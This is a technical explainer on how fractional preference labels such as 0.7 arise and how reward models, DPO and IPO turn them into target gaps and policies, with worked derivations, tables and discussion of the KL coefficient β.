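# Graded and fractional preference labels in RLHF, DPO and IPO: what "A is better 70% of the time" captures and what it leaves out

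## Where fractional preference labels come from

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Most of these judgements enter training as hard labels, which record only which response won. A fractional label, also called a soft label, instead gives the pair a number between 0 and 1. The number might be 0.7 because seven of ten raters chose response A, or because a judge put the chance that A is better at 70%.

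Developers use preferences to train models on tasks where there is no correct answer to check against. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places preference training within post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Other parts of post-training teach the model to follow instructions or drill it on problems, such as mathematics, whose results a program can check. Preference training deals mostly with style and with qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better, a question whose answer nobody can look up.

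### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light much more strongly than red, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. Response B gives the same explanation over four paragraphs, then adds why sunsets are red and why the sky doesn't look violet. A rater reads both and picks one. The developers repeat this for thousands of prompts and record each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses in a table.

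In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the table to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a response. They adjust it until winners tend to score higher than losers. Then they train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

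The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what the raters saw, so training the policy only to maximize its scores goes wrong. The developers therefore keep a fixed earlier copy of the model, the reference policy, and add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

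Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a positive strength. The probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two, so strengths of 7 and 3 give A a probability of 0.7. Reward models work with the logarithms of these strengths, which are the scores r, and the same rule becomes

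P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The logarithms of 7 and 3 are about 1.95 and 1.10. Their difference is 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 0.70. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.95 and 101.10 would give the same result. The rule also links separate comparisons. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third response C 70% of the time, the rule predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, though real raters may not follow this pattern.

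Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same table without a separate reward model. If a policy is trained perfectly against a reward with a KL penalty, the reward difference between A and B can be calculated from how much training has raised the log-probability of A relative to B, compared with the reference policy. DPO trains on this log-ratio gap directly and widens it in the winner's favour.

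Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) warn in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if A always wins, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in scores, and the KL penalty becomes ineffective. Their identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same pairs and log-ratio gap but targets a finite gap set by the preference probability.

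### Five facts behind one number

A label of 0.7 for response A can reflect five quite different situations. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which adapts DPO to fractional labels, treats the label as an estimate of a true preference probability, meaning that A is better than the other response "at a 70% chance". According to the paper, the estimate may come from the votes of several people or from an AI judge's scoring, and error may have flipped some of the votes. The label can also come from a rater who wavers or from one who says A is "slightly better".

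A 70% label can describe one person who wavers. If she saw the two sky answers on a hundred separate days, with no memory of the earlier days, she would choose A on seventy of them. People do waver. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their first answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better".

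A rater who independently picks A with probability 0.7 each time agrees with herself 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the repeat rate for the "slightly better" pairs was close to what such a rater would produce. But there were only 29 of these pairs, and a change to "about the same" would also have counted as a failure to repeat. Such a rater finds the two answers close, so getting B from a model now and then does her little harm, unless her changes of mind depend on something the model could detect, such as whether she is in a hurry.

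A label of 0.7 can also come from ten raters with firm preferences. Seven want the short answer, A, and would always choose it, while three are curious about sunsets and would always choose the long one. Here 0.7 is a vote share, and no rater finds the answers close. Giving everyone A fails the same three people on every such question. A better model would try to work out which kind of reader is asking, or give the two-sentence answer and offer to go on.

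Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over people, which comes from the "randomness of the choice of the human we ask". A vote share also depends on how ties and strength of preference are counted. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds fractional labels from several public datasets and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Six votes for A, two for B and two ties therefore give 0.7, the same label as seven votes for A and three for B. For MultiPref, one of those datasets, "clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as one full vote.

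A fractional label can come from a single rater who says that A is slightly better and would say so every time. The 0.7 is then a grade, and someone had to choose which number "slightly better" stands for. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes 0.75 and suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers that response. This gives the number a definite meaning, but it changes the question, because raters now have to estimate other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

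Grades do carry some information about whether other raters would agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset by setting aside one rater at a time and comparing that rater's choice with the others' grades, on pairs where the others all favoured the same response. The results supported a link between the grades and whether the remaining rater agreed, but did not establish that the steps between grades are equal or that a grade works as a probability. For the sky answers, a plain "slightly better" means that A should be preferred every time, but by a small margin that any more important consideration should outweigh. If the longer answer also cleared up a misconception in the user's question, that might well be enough to make it the better answer.

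A rater can also be unsure about a fact that could be checked. Suppose she would prefer B if its account of the missing violet is correct, and A otherwise. She thinks the account is probably wrong, and puts the chance that A is better at 70%. Asking ten more raters who know no more optics than she does would add little. Checking the account would move the label to 0 or 1, and a model that can check it should do so before answering. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes pooling many hard labels from asking the judge directly for a probability, the two ways of getting a fractional label that matter here.

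The second route is easy with AI judges. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked a language model which of two responses was better and took the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses affected the verdict, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives A 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, the label is 0.7, a probability the judge gave in neither order. A judge that gives a probability of 0.7 is also not necessarily right 70% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes AI feedback as replacing the human comparison probability with an AI's, and warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort what the policy learns.

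The last case is error. Everyone prefers the short answer, A, but some raters mix up the columns or click the wrong button, so three in ten records are reversed. The model should still give A every time, as if the label were 1, because the missing 0.3 comes from recording mistakes. Error can also mix with real disagreement. If a share p of choices truly favours A and each record flips with probability ε, the expected share of records for A is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This is 0.7 both when p = 1 and ε = 0.3 and when p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25.

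If a policy copies the label, giving A to 70% of users at random and B to the rest, the effect on users depends on where the label came from. The waverer hardly minds. The rater who finds A slightly better gets a slightly worse answer 30% of the time. Where the records contain errors, 30% of users get an answer that nobody wants. In the divided population, 42% of users get the answer they would have rejected (0.7 × 0.3 for those who wanted A, plus 0.3 × 0.7 for those who wanted B), while giving everyone A would have disappointed only 30%. The same figures apply to the unsure rater if her 70% is accurate, with copying the label picking the worse answer 42% of the time and always choosing A doing so 30% of the time.

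### A fraction that nobody observed

Most preference datasets don't include a fractional label such as 0.7. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that the vast majority used a single rater or released only the aggregate, so the share of raters behind a label was often unavailable. The sky pair would appear as one row in which A won, or in which B won if the single rater was one of the three who like long answers. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice as if it were unanimous.

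Adding raters improves the estimate slowly. Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and if the true share is 0.7, all three will choose A about a third of the time. Even seven votes out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Developers often collect graded preferences too, but in Lambert's account almost everyone reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response before training. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team asked raters for four grades, merged the top two and discarded pairs that received either of the other two.

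A reward model can still learn a preference of 0.7 when none of its labels are fractional, by averaging over many similar pairs that were each judged once. If the data contains thousands of pairs that compare a short explanation with a long one, and the short one wins in 70% of them, a reward model that treats these pairs alike will score the short explanation about 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 0.7 probability of being preferred.

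Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) argue in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparison data encode the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt, whatever process produced the choices. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent those probabilities, fitting it with enough data recovers them; otherwise it finds the nearest set of probabilities that the model can represent. Either way, the fit doesn't depend on why the short answer won 70% of the time. Wavering raters, a divided public, careless clicking or some mix of these could have produced that figure. Lambert lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the field's open questions.

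A training method has to turn the number into a definite change in the policy, so it can't leave open which of the five facts the number reflects. A change that is appropriate when the public is divided may be wrong when a labeler clicked carelessly. For each method, we therefore need to ask which fact it assumes and whether that assumption is true of the people or machines that supplied the labels.

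## What reward models, DPO and IPO do with a label of 0.7

Reward models, DPO and IPO each turn a preference label into a target gap between two responses. Given a label of 0.7 for A over B, training widens the gap until it reaches the target, and narrows it if it overshoots. The targets differ so much that, in a toy case with only two possible responses, the same label can produce a policy that gives A 55% of the time or 99.98% of the time, depending on the method and one setting.

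### The score gap in a reward model

Write d for the score gap, r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters choose A with probability σ(d). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. With a fractional label p it becomes a weighted sum over the two possible choices:

loss(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d).

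The first term falls as the gap grows and the second rises. The slope of the sum is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the label, which means

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.7, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(7/3), or 0.847. The loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a gap of zero and 0.949 for a gap of 3, so a reward model that scores A far too high relative to B does worse than one that scores them equally. With a hard label, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

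This loss accepted fractional labels from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. Incomparable pairs were dropped and ties were coded as half a preference for each clip, so every label was 0, 0.5 or 1. A tie pulls the two clips' scores together, and Christiano et al. noted that ties help the reward model as long as they aren't too common. But a label of 0.5 would also describe a pair on which two raters disagreed completely.

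They also assumed that 10% of the time the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Under this rule a label of 0.7 implies a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85, since random answers account for some of the votes against A. The difference is much larger for labels near 0.95. If 19 raters in 20 choose A, the plain rule gives a gap of 2.94, while the rule with random answers gives an infinite one, because 95% is the share you'd expect if one answer in ten were random and every other answer favored A. The assumption also limits the loss on a reversed label to about 3, whereas under the plain rule that loss grows without bound as the gap widens.

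### From scores to a policy

In RLHF the score gap is only an intermediate result. The policy then maximises its average score minus β times the KL penalty, so β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of one half. If the trained policy gives A the probability x, it maximises

x r(A) + (1 − x) r(B) − β [x ln 2x + (1 − x) ln 2(1 − x)].

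Setting the slope to zero gives ln(x / (1 − x)) = d/β. With more than two responses, the same reasoning gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

At β = 1, a score gap of 0.847 gives the policy odds of 7 to 3 of producing A rather than B, matching the label. At β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,780 to 1. The reward model still predicts that 70% of choices will favour A, but the policy almost never produces B. This near-certainty comes from β, which the developers chose without looking at this pair. Whether it suits users depends on where the 0.7 came from.

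DPO runs the same calculation backwards. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through the steps. Take the logarithm of the best policy and solve for the reward, which gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / πref(y)) + β ln Z,

where π is the policy, πref is the reference, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains is r(A) − r(B) = βh, where

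h = ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(πref(A) / πref(B))

is the log-ratio gap. DPO puts βh into the cross-entropy loss in place of d, so the loss is lowest when βh = 0.847. At β = 0.1 that means h = 8.47. As *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* puts it, the strength of the push on a pair is the label minus the probability that the policy currently implies, and it vanishes when the two are equal.

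Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if raters' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the best-fitting scores are finite.

Lambert shows that standard DPO code takes only the log-probabilities of a chosen and a rejected response. To use the 0.7, a developer has to add the second term of the loss, a change researchers call conservative DPO. Without it, the code treats the pair as a plain win for A.

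A gap of 8.47 multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 4,780, so the policy's actual odds also depend on the reference. A particular four-paragraph answer is far less likely than a particular two-sentence one, but DPO changes their ratio by the same factor regardless of length. The loss also doesn't fix A's absolute probability, since training can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as B's probability falls faster. Lambert shows this in a small model, Olmo 1B, where the log-probability of the chosen responses could drift down even as the gap widened.

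### IPO and its finite gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO by rewriting the objective that RLHF and DPO maximise in terms of preference probabilities instead of scores. Their general objective, ΨPO, is the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus τ times the KL penalty. Here y is a response from the policy being trained, y′ is a competing response from a fixed sampling policy, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function.

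If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, setting Ψ to the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), gives the objective used in RLHF and DPO. Log-odds change fastest near 0 and 1, so raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable. IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so each percentage point counts the same and a response can add at most 1.

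The best policy has the same form as before, but with each response's average probability of being preferred (its Borda score) in place of its reward. Suppose the sampling policy is equally likely to produce either of the two sky answers. Half the time A is compared with itself, which counts as 0.5, and half the time with B, which gives 0.7. A's average is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so h = 0.2/τ. At τ = 0.1, h is 2 and the best policy gives A a probability of about 88%.

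In practice nobody knows these averages, so IPO trains on individual comparisons. Each recorded win sets a target of 1/(2τ) for the winner's log-ratio gap, and the loss is the squared distance from that target. A win for B sets the opposite target, so with a label p the loss is

p (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))²,

which is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). For 0.7 and τ = 0.1 this is again 2. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the pairs the sampling policy produces, this loss differs only by a constant from one built on the true averages.

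The table gives the target h for four labels. The percentages are A's share of the probability when A and B are the only responses and the reference model gives them equal probability.

| Label for A | Reward-model gap | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 8.47 (99.98%) | 0.85 (70%) | 2 (88%) | 0.2 (55%) |
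| 0.9 | 2.20 | 21.97 (over 99.99%) | 2.20 (90%) | 4 (98%) | 0.4 (60%) |
| 1 | infinite | infinite (100%) | infinite (100%) | 5 (99.3%) | 0.5 (62%) |

β and τ are on different scales, because β weighs the KL penalty against log-odds and τ weighs it against probabilities, so comparing the two columns marked 0.1 doesn't show that IPO is the more cautious method. For labels close to 0.5, IPO matches DPO when τ is a quarter of β. The ratio τ/β needed for a match is 0.236 at a label of 0.7 and 0.182 at 0.9, and at 1 no positive τ gives a match. IPO differs from DPO in how much the gap grows from one label to another. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies the DPO gap by 2.6 and the IPO gap by 2, and going from 0.9 to 1 increases the IPO gap by only a quarter.

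IPO's notation is also easy to misread because it varies between sources. Lambert writes the coefficient as β, while *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes β as a factor in h and then applies what looks like the same target. Read literally, that version gives a log-ratio gap of 20 for a label of 0.7 and a coefficient of 0.1, while the formula above gives 2.

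### Why hard labels cause trouble

The bottom row of the table applies to most real datasets, because their labels are hard. The KL penalty stops working there, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn, because dividing an infinite score gap by a larger β leaves it infinite.

Small groups of raters often agree unanimously, even though unanimous preferences may be rare in the wider population. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will all choose A about half the time. The data then look the same as if everyone always preferred A, and DPO cannot recover the 0.8 from that pair alone.

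*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to a whole dataset in which every response appears in only one pair and each pair has one hard label. If the model can adjust each response's probability separately, every policy that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite gap on every pair, for any β. Worse, the loss doesn't determine where the probability taken from the losers goes. Some of these policies give almost none of it to the winners and nearly all of it to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

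A language model can't adjust each response separately, because its parameters are shared and training on one short explanation affects others like it. This sharing lets a reward model learn 0.7 from thousands of similar pairs with one vote each. But Fisch and colleagues point out that models have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs, so their assumption that responses can be adjusted separately is closer to practice than it may seem. Developers usually stop training early, which also keeps the gaps finite, but the result then depends on when they stop.

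The reward model in RLHF has the same infinite target, yet RLHF seems to be less affected. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since in practice the reward model learns only a finite gap and the policy is trained on that gap. Christiano and colleagues kept their reward model from fitting too closely by penalising large weights, tuning the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

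In a simplified case with a single hard label, adding a penalty of 0.05d² to the loss, where d is the score gap, reduces the best gap from infinity to 1.63, which corresponds to an 84% preference for A. The policy then favours A by about 5 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 12 million to 1 at β = 0.1. Because the reward gap is finite, β affects the policy again, but a small β still makes the policy extreme.

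DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. Fisch and colleagues restore it by fitting a reward model, then training the policy so that βh matches the model's score gap. If the reward model was trained on many comparisons of short and long explanations and scores A 0.847 higher, the target for h at β = 0.1 is 8.47, even if this pair had only one vote. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

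Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument in small simulations, with no prompts and no language model. The policy was a set of probabilities over three options, a, b and c, starting from a uniform reference. In one experiment, the data contained three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained a policy with each method for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds. DPO gave all the probability to a at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, while IPO stayed close to uniform when the penalty was strong.

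In another simulation, option c never wins, which is common when there are many possible responses and few comparisons. In the reported results, DPO drove the probability of c to zero whatever the strength of the penalty, while under IPO it fell gradually as the penalty weakened. However, the printed dataset contains only a win for a over b and a win for b over a. With that dataset, c appears in neither the DPO nor the IPO loss, so the results make sense only if training also included a comparison that c lost.

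The last simulation uses fractional preference probabilities for four options. Option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.99 but loses to options 3 and 4 with probability 0.75. Option 4 beats each of the others with probability 0.75. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, DPO converged on option 1 and IPO on option 4, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99. Those probabilities alone don't explain the result, although log-odds do magnify differences between probabilities near 1. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average probability of winning. Counting each option's comparison with itself as 0.5, that average is 0.69 for option 4 and 0.50 for option 1, so DPO trained to its optimum would also choose option 4. The reported difference must therefore depend partly on how the simulation sampled comparisons or how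 long it trained.

The case for IPO on hard labels therefore rests mainly on the algebra, which is sound. The case is weaker for labels like 0.7, because DPO's target is already finite and β already regularizes the policy.

### Ten votes and one fraction

Developers with ten votes on the sky pair, seven for A and three for B, can store them as ten rows with hard labels, average them into one row labelled 0.7, or take the majority and record a win for A.

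Ten rows and one averaged row pull the model in the same direction with the same average strength. At a score gap d, each vote for A pushes the gap up by 1 − σ(d) and each vote for B pushes it down by σ(d). The average push is

0.7 (1 − σ(d)) − 0.3 σ(d) = 0.7 − σ(d),

which is exactly the push from a single label of 0.7. At the start of training, when d = 0, seven pushes of 0.5 up and three of 0.5 down average out to 0.2 up. The same holds for DPO, with βh in place of d, and for IPO, where seven targets of 5 and three of −5 at τ = 0.1 average to the target of 2. Individual votes make training noisier, since a batch may happen to contain only votes for B, but they lead to the same place.

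Because of this equality, fractional labels fit easily into existing methods, but they contain no information that the separate votes didn't.

Taking the majority vote discards the three votes for B and raises the label from 0.7 to 1, the same label a ten-to-nothing vote would get. This raises the target gap from 8.47 to infinity in DPO, and from 2 to 5 in IPO at τ = 0.1.

Averaging keeps the share but loses the number of votes. Seven out of ten and 700 out of 1,000 both give 0.7, though the first is compatible with a true share of 40% and the second narrows it to between about 67% and 73%. The count has no effect on an unpenalised fit to this one pair, because the best gap is 0.847 either way. But with the earlier penalty of 0.05d², one row labelled 0.7 gives a gap of 0.58, ten separate votes give 0.81, and a hundred votes split 70 to 30 give 0.84. More votes rightly outweigh the penalty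 and bring the gap closer to 0.847. A developer who averages the votes can keep this effect by also recording the number of votes and weighting each row by it.

### How one pair constrains another

Real datasets compare responses with several others, so the scores have to fit all the comparisons at once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain, so scores that give 0.7 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C must also give 0.845 for A over C, even if the label for that pair is different.

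Suppose raters prefer A to C only 60% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit spaces the scores evenly, 0.417 apart. The model then predicts 0.60 for A over B, where the label is 0.7, and 0.70 for A over C, where the label is 0.6. The DPO target for A and B at β = 0.1 drops from 8.47 to 4.17. If raters instead prefer C to A 70% of the time, the preferences form a cycle and the best fit gives all three the same score, so DPO leaves the policy equal to the reference even though every label is 0.7.

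The constraint can also make predictions fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that the implied third probability is most sensitive to changes in the other two when they are near 0 or 1. Suppose A beats a bad response C with probability 0.99, and C beats B with probability 0.02. The model implies that A beats B with probability 0.67. If the first number drops to 0.98, the implied probability falls to 0.50. When both inputs are near 0.7, changing one of them by one percentage point moves the third probability by only about 0.6 points.

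The usual number of raters is too small to distinguish 0.99 from 0.98. With ten raters, the most likely outcome in both cases is ten votes to none. Comparing A and B, two good responses, with a very bad one therefore gives little evidence about whether people prefer A or B, even though the model will produce a number. Comparing A and B directly is much more informative, and a label of 0.7 on such a pair falls in the range where the model is fairly stable.

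IPO needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, and its gaps don't have to reproduce these chains of odds, but they do depend on which responses the sampling policy supplies for comparison. If the policy supplies all three responses equally often in the consistent example, where A beats C with probability 0.845, the average preference is 0.68 for A and 0.50 for B. At τ = 0.1, the gap between A and B is then 1.82. Without C it was 2, even though the label on the pair was the same. DPO's gap stays at 8.47 because the Bradley-Terry model fits every pair exactly here.

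*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence for IPO in general. When preferences are consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks the responses correctly however developers sample them, though the sampling changes the size of the gaps. Correct ranking is not guaranteed for arbitrary preferences. For any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which IPO does not give the highest probability to a response that beats every other response head to head. The formula h = (2p − 1)/(2τ) therefore gives the exact gap for an isolated pair, but in a larger dataset other factors also affect the gap.

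### The two roles of β

In the DPO derivation, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also contains an assumption about the raters. The logistic rule σ(r(A) − r(B)) does not allow for some raters being more consistent than others. A more general version is σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s), where s is the scale of the raters' noise. When s is large, even a big difference in quality produces choices close to fifty-fifty.

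If λ is the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective, the reward difference is λh, the predicted probability is σ(λh/s), and DPO's β is λ/s. Only this ratio appears in the loss, so λ = 0.1 with s = 1 and λ = 0.2 with s = 2 both give β = 0.1. In the first case, a label of 0.7 means that A is better by 0.847 units of reward. In the second, A is better by 1.69 units, the raters are twice as noisy, and the penalty for departing from the reference is twice as large. DPO trains the same policy in both cases, and they cannot be distinguished with any amount of preference data unless something outside the comparisons fixes the size of a unit of reward.

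So you can't tell from a vote share alone whether careful raters find A slightly better or careless raters find it much better. Standard practice sets s = 1, which means measuring quality in units of the raters' own inconsistency. This works when one group of similar raters labels everything. But if careful raters label the science questions and hurried ones label the poems, a label of 0.7 stands for a different gap in quality in each set, and a single β treats the two gaps as the same.

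β affects the speed of training as well. The usual advice, which Lambert repeats, is that a large β keeps the policy near the reference and a small one lets it move away. This is correct for the best policy, the one that training would reach if it ran to the end. But β also multiplies every update. At the start of DPO training, the push on a hard label is β/2, so halving β halves the first step.

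Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preferences with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. At the smallest β, 0.0005, the policy barely moved. It moved furthest at 0.002, where the KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token, and less far at 0.01, where it reached 0.54. He explains this by supposing that training effectively stops on a pair once the push falls below some small threshold. On that assumption, training on hard labels never starts if β is less than twice the threshold.

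The problem doesn't show up in the loss, which depends only on the product of β and h. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, had nearly identical validation losses at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, with learning rates chosen to compensate. Their distances from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β removes the effect on step size and leaves the best policy unchanged. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, partly hide the effect. All the experiments used models of at most four billion parameters.

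By the same reasoning, fractional labels should stall sooner than hard ones. The first push is 0.2β for a label of 0.7 and 0.5β for a hard label, so a pair labelled 0.7 has no effect unless β is at least five times the stopping threshold. Kruzhilov estimates that threshold at about 0.0006 in the HelpSteer3 runs. Hard labels moved the policy furthest at β = 0.002, but at that setting the first push from a pair labelled 0.7 would be 0.0004, which is below the threshold. The pair's gap would stay near zero instead of approaching the 424 that the formula gives.

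## The view that a fraction is a probability to be matched

A label of 0.7 can be read as a forecast that a new rater comparing the two sky answers would prefer A with probability 0.7. On this view, training succeeds when the model also predicts 0.7. Choices are partly random, since the same rater can waver and different raters may have different tastes. No model can predict every comparison correctly, so the best it can do is predict the probabilities accurately.

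A hard label doesn't record those odds, because it is the same for a pair that splits raters 51 to 49 as for a pair on which everyone agrees. A model can still recover the odds by averaging over many similar pairs, but a large model may memorise the individual labels instead, and then its score gaps keep growing. A label of 0.7 prevents this unlimited growth because its target gap is finite.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, saw both patterns in practice. They trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on UltraFeedback for three passes, once with hard labels and once with fractions computed from quality ratings. With hard labels, the gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply in the third pass, and the model's score fell on MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. With fractions, the gaps stayed moderate and the score rose. Calibration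 error, the average difference between a model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices are correct, was 0.198 with hard labels and 0.097 with fractions.

### Conservative DPO

The basic form of this idea is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed in a short note in 2023. Mitchell allowed for a small probability ε that the recorded winner is the wrong one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the loss as a weighted sum of the DPO loss for the recorded winner and the DPO loss with the two responses swapped:

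loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(βh) − ε ln σ(−βh).

With ε = 0.3, this is the DPO loss for a label of 0.7. The technique is a version of label smoothing, a long-standing method for reducing overfitting in classifiers.

In Mitchell's version, ε is a single constant, so every pair gets the same label, including pairs on which raters would never disagree. The conservative loss in PyTorch's library code also takes one smoothing value for all pairs, and the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes a data format with no field for a fraction. A developer who has the ten separate votes can work around this by entering each vote as its own row.

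Smoothing every label equally protects against infinite gaps but adds no information about which comparisons were close. In the UltraFeedback experiment, Kim and colleagues found that conservative DPO, which smooths this way, scored 7.12 on MT-bench with ε at either 0.1 or 0.2, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.53 for fractions that varied from pair to pair. If that result holds generally, fractional labels help because they are informative, so their source matters a good deal.

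### Targets from votes

The obvious source is a vote share, but a share based on a few votes is unreliable. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO* (short for Vote-based Preference Optimization), treat the true share as unknown. They give it a prior distribution, Beta(c, c), which is symmetric around one half, and update it on the votes. If v₁ people chose A and v₂ chose B, the average of the updated distribution is

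(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

as if c extra people had voted for each side. Cho and colleagues use this number as the label in both DPO and IPO, usually with c = 1, which means that before any votes come in every share is equally likely.

| Votes for A | Raw share | Label with c = 1 | DPO target h, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 6.93 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 6.93 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.7 | 0.696 | 8.29 |

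A single vote no longer sets an infinite target, which is an improvement. But one vote out of one and seven out of ten get the same label, even though ten votes are much better evidence. The standard deviation of the updated distribution is 0.24 after one vote and 0.13 after ten. The label keeps only that distribution's mean, so the pair still needs a weight that reflects its number of votes.

Pulling each label towards one half also causes a problem when the model learns across pairs. Suppose there are thousands of pairs like the sky pair, each with a true share of 0.7 and one vote. About 70% of the labels will be 0.667 and the rest 0.333, so they average 0.567, and a model that treats the pairs alike will learn 0.567. Hard labels would have averaged 0.7. The formula gives the best estimate for a pair considered alone, but a model that already pools similar pairs will learn a probability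 too close to one half. With ten votes per pair, the labels average 0.667 and the error is small.

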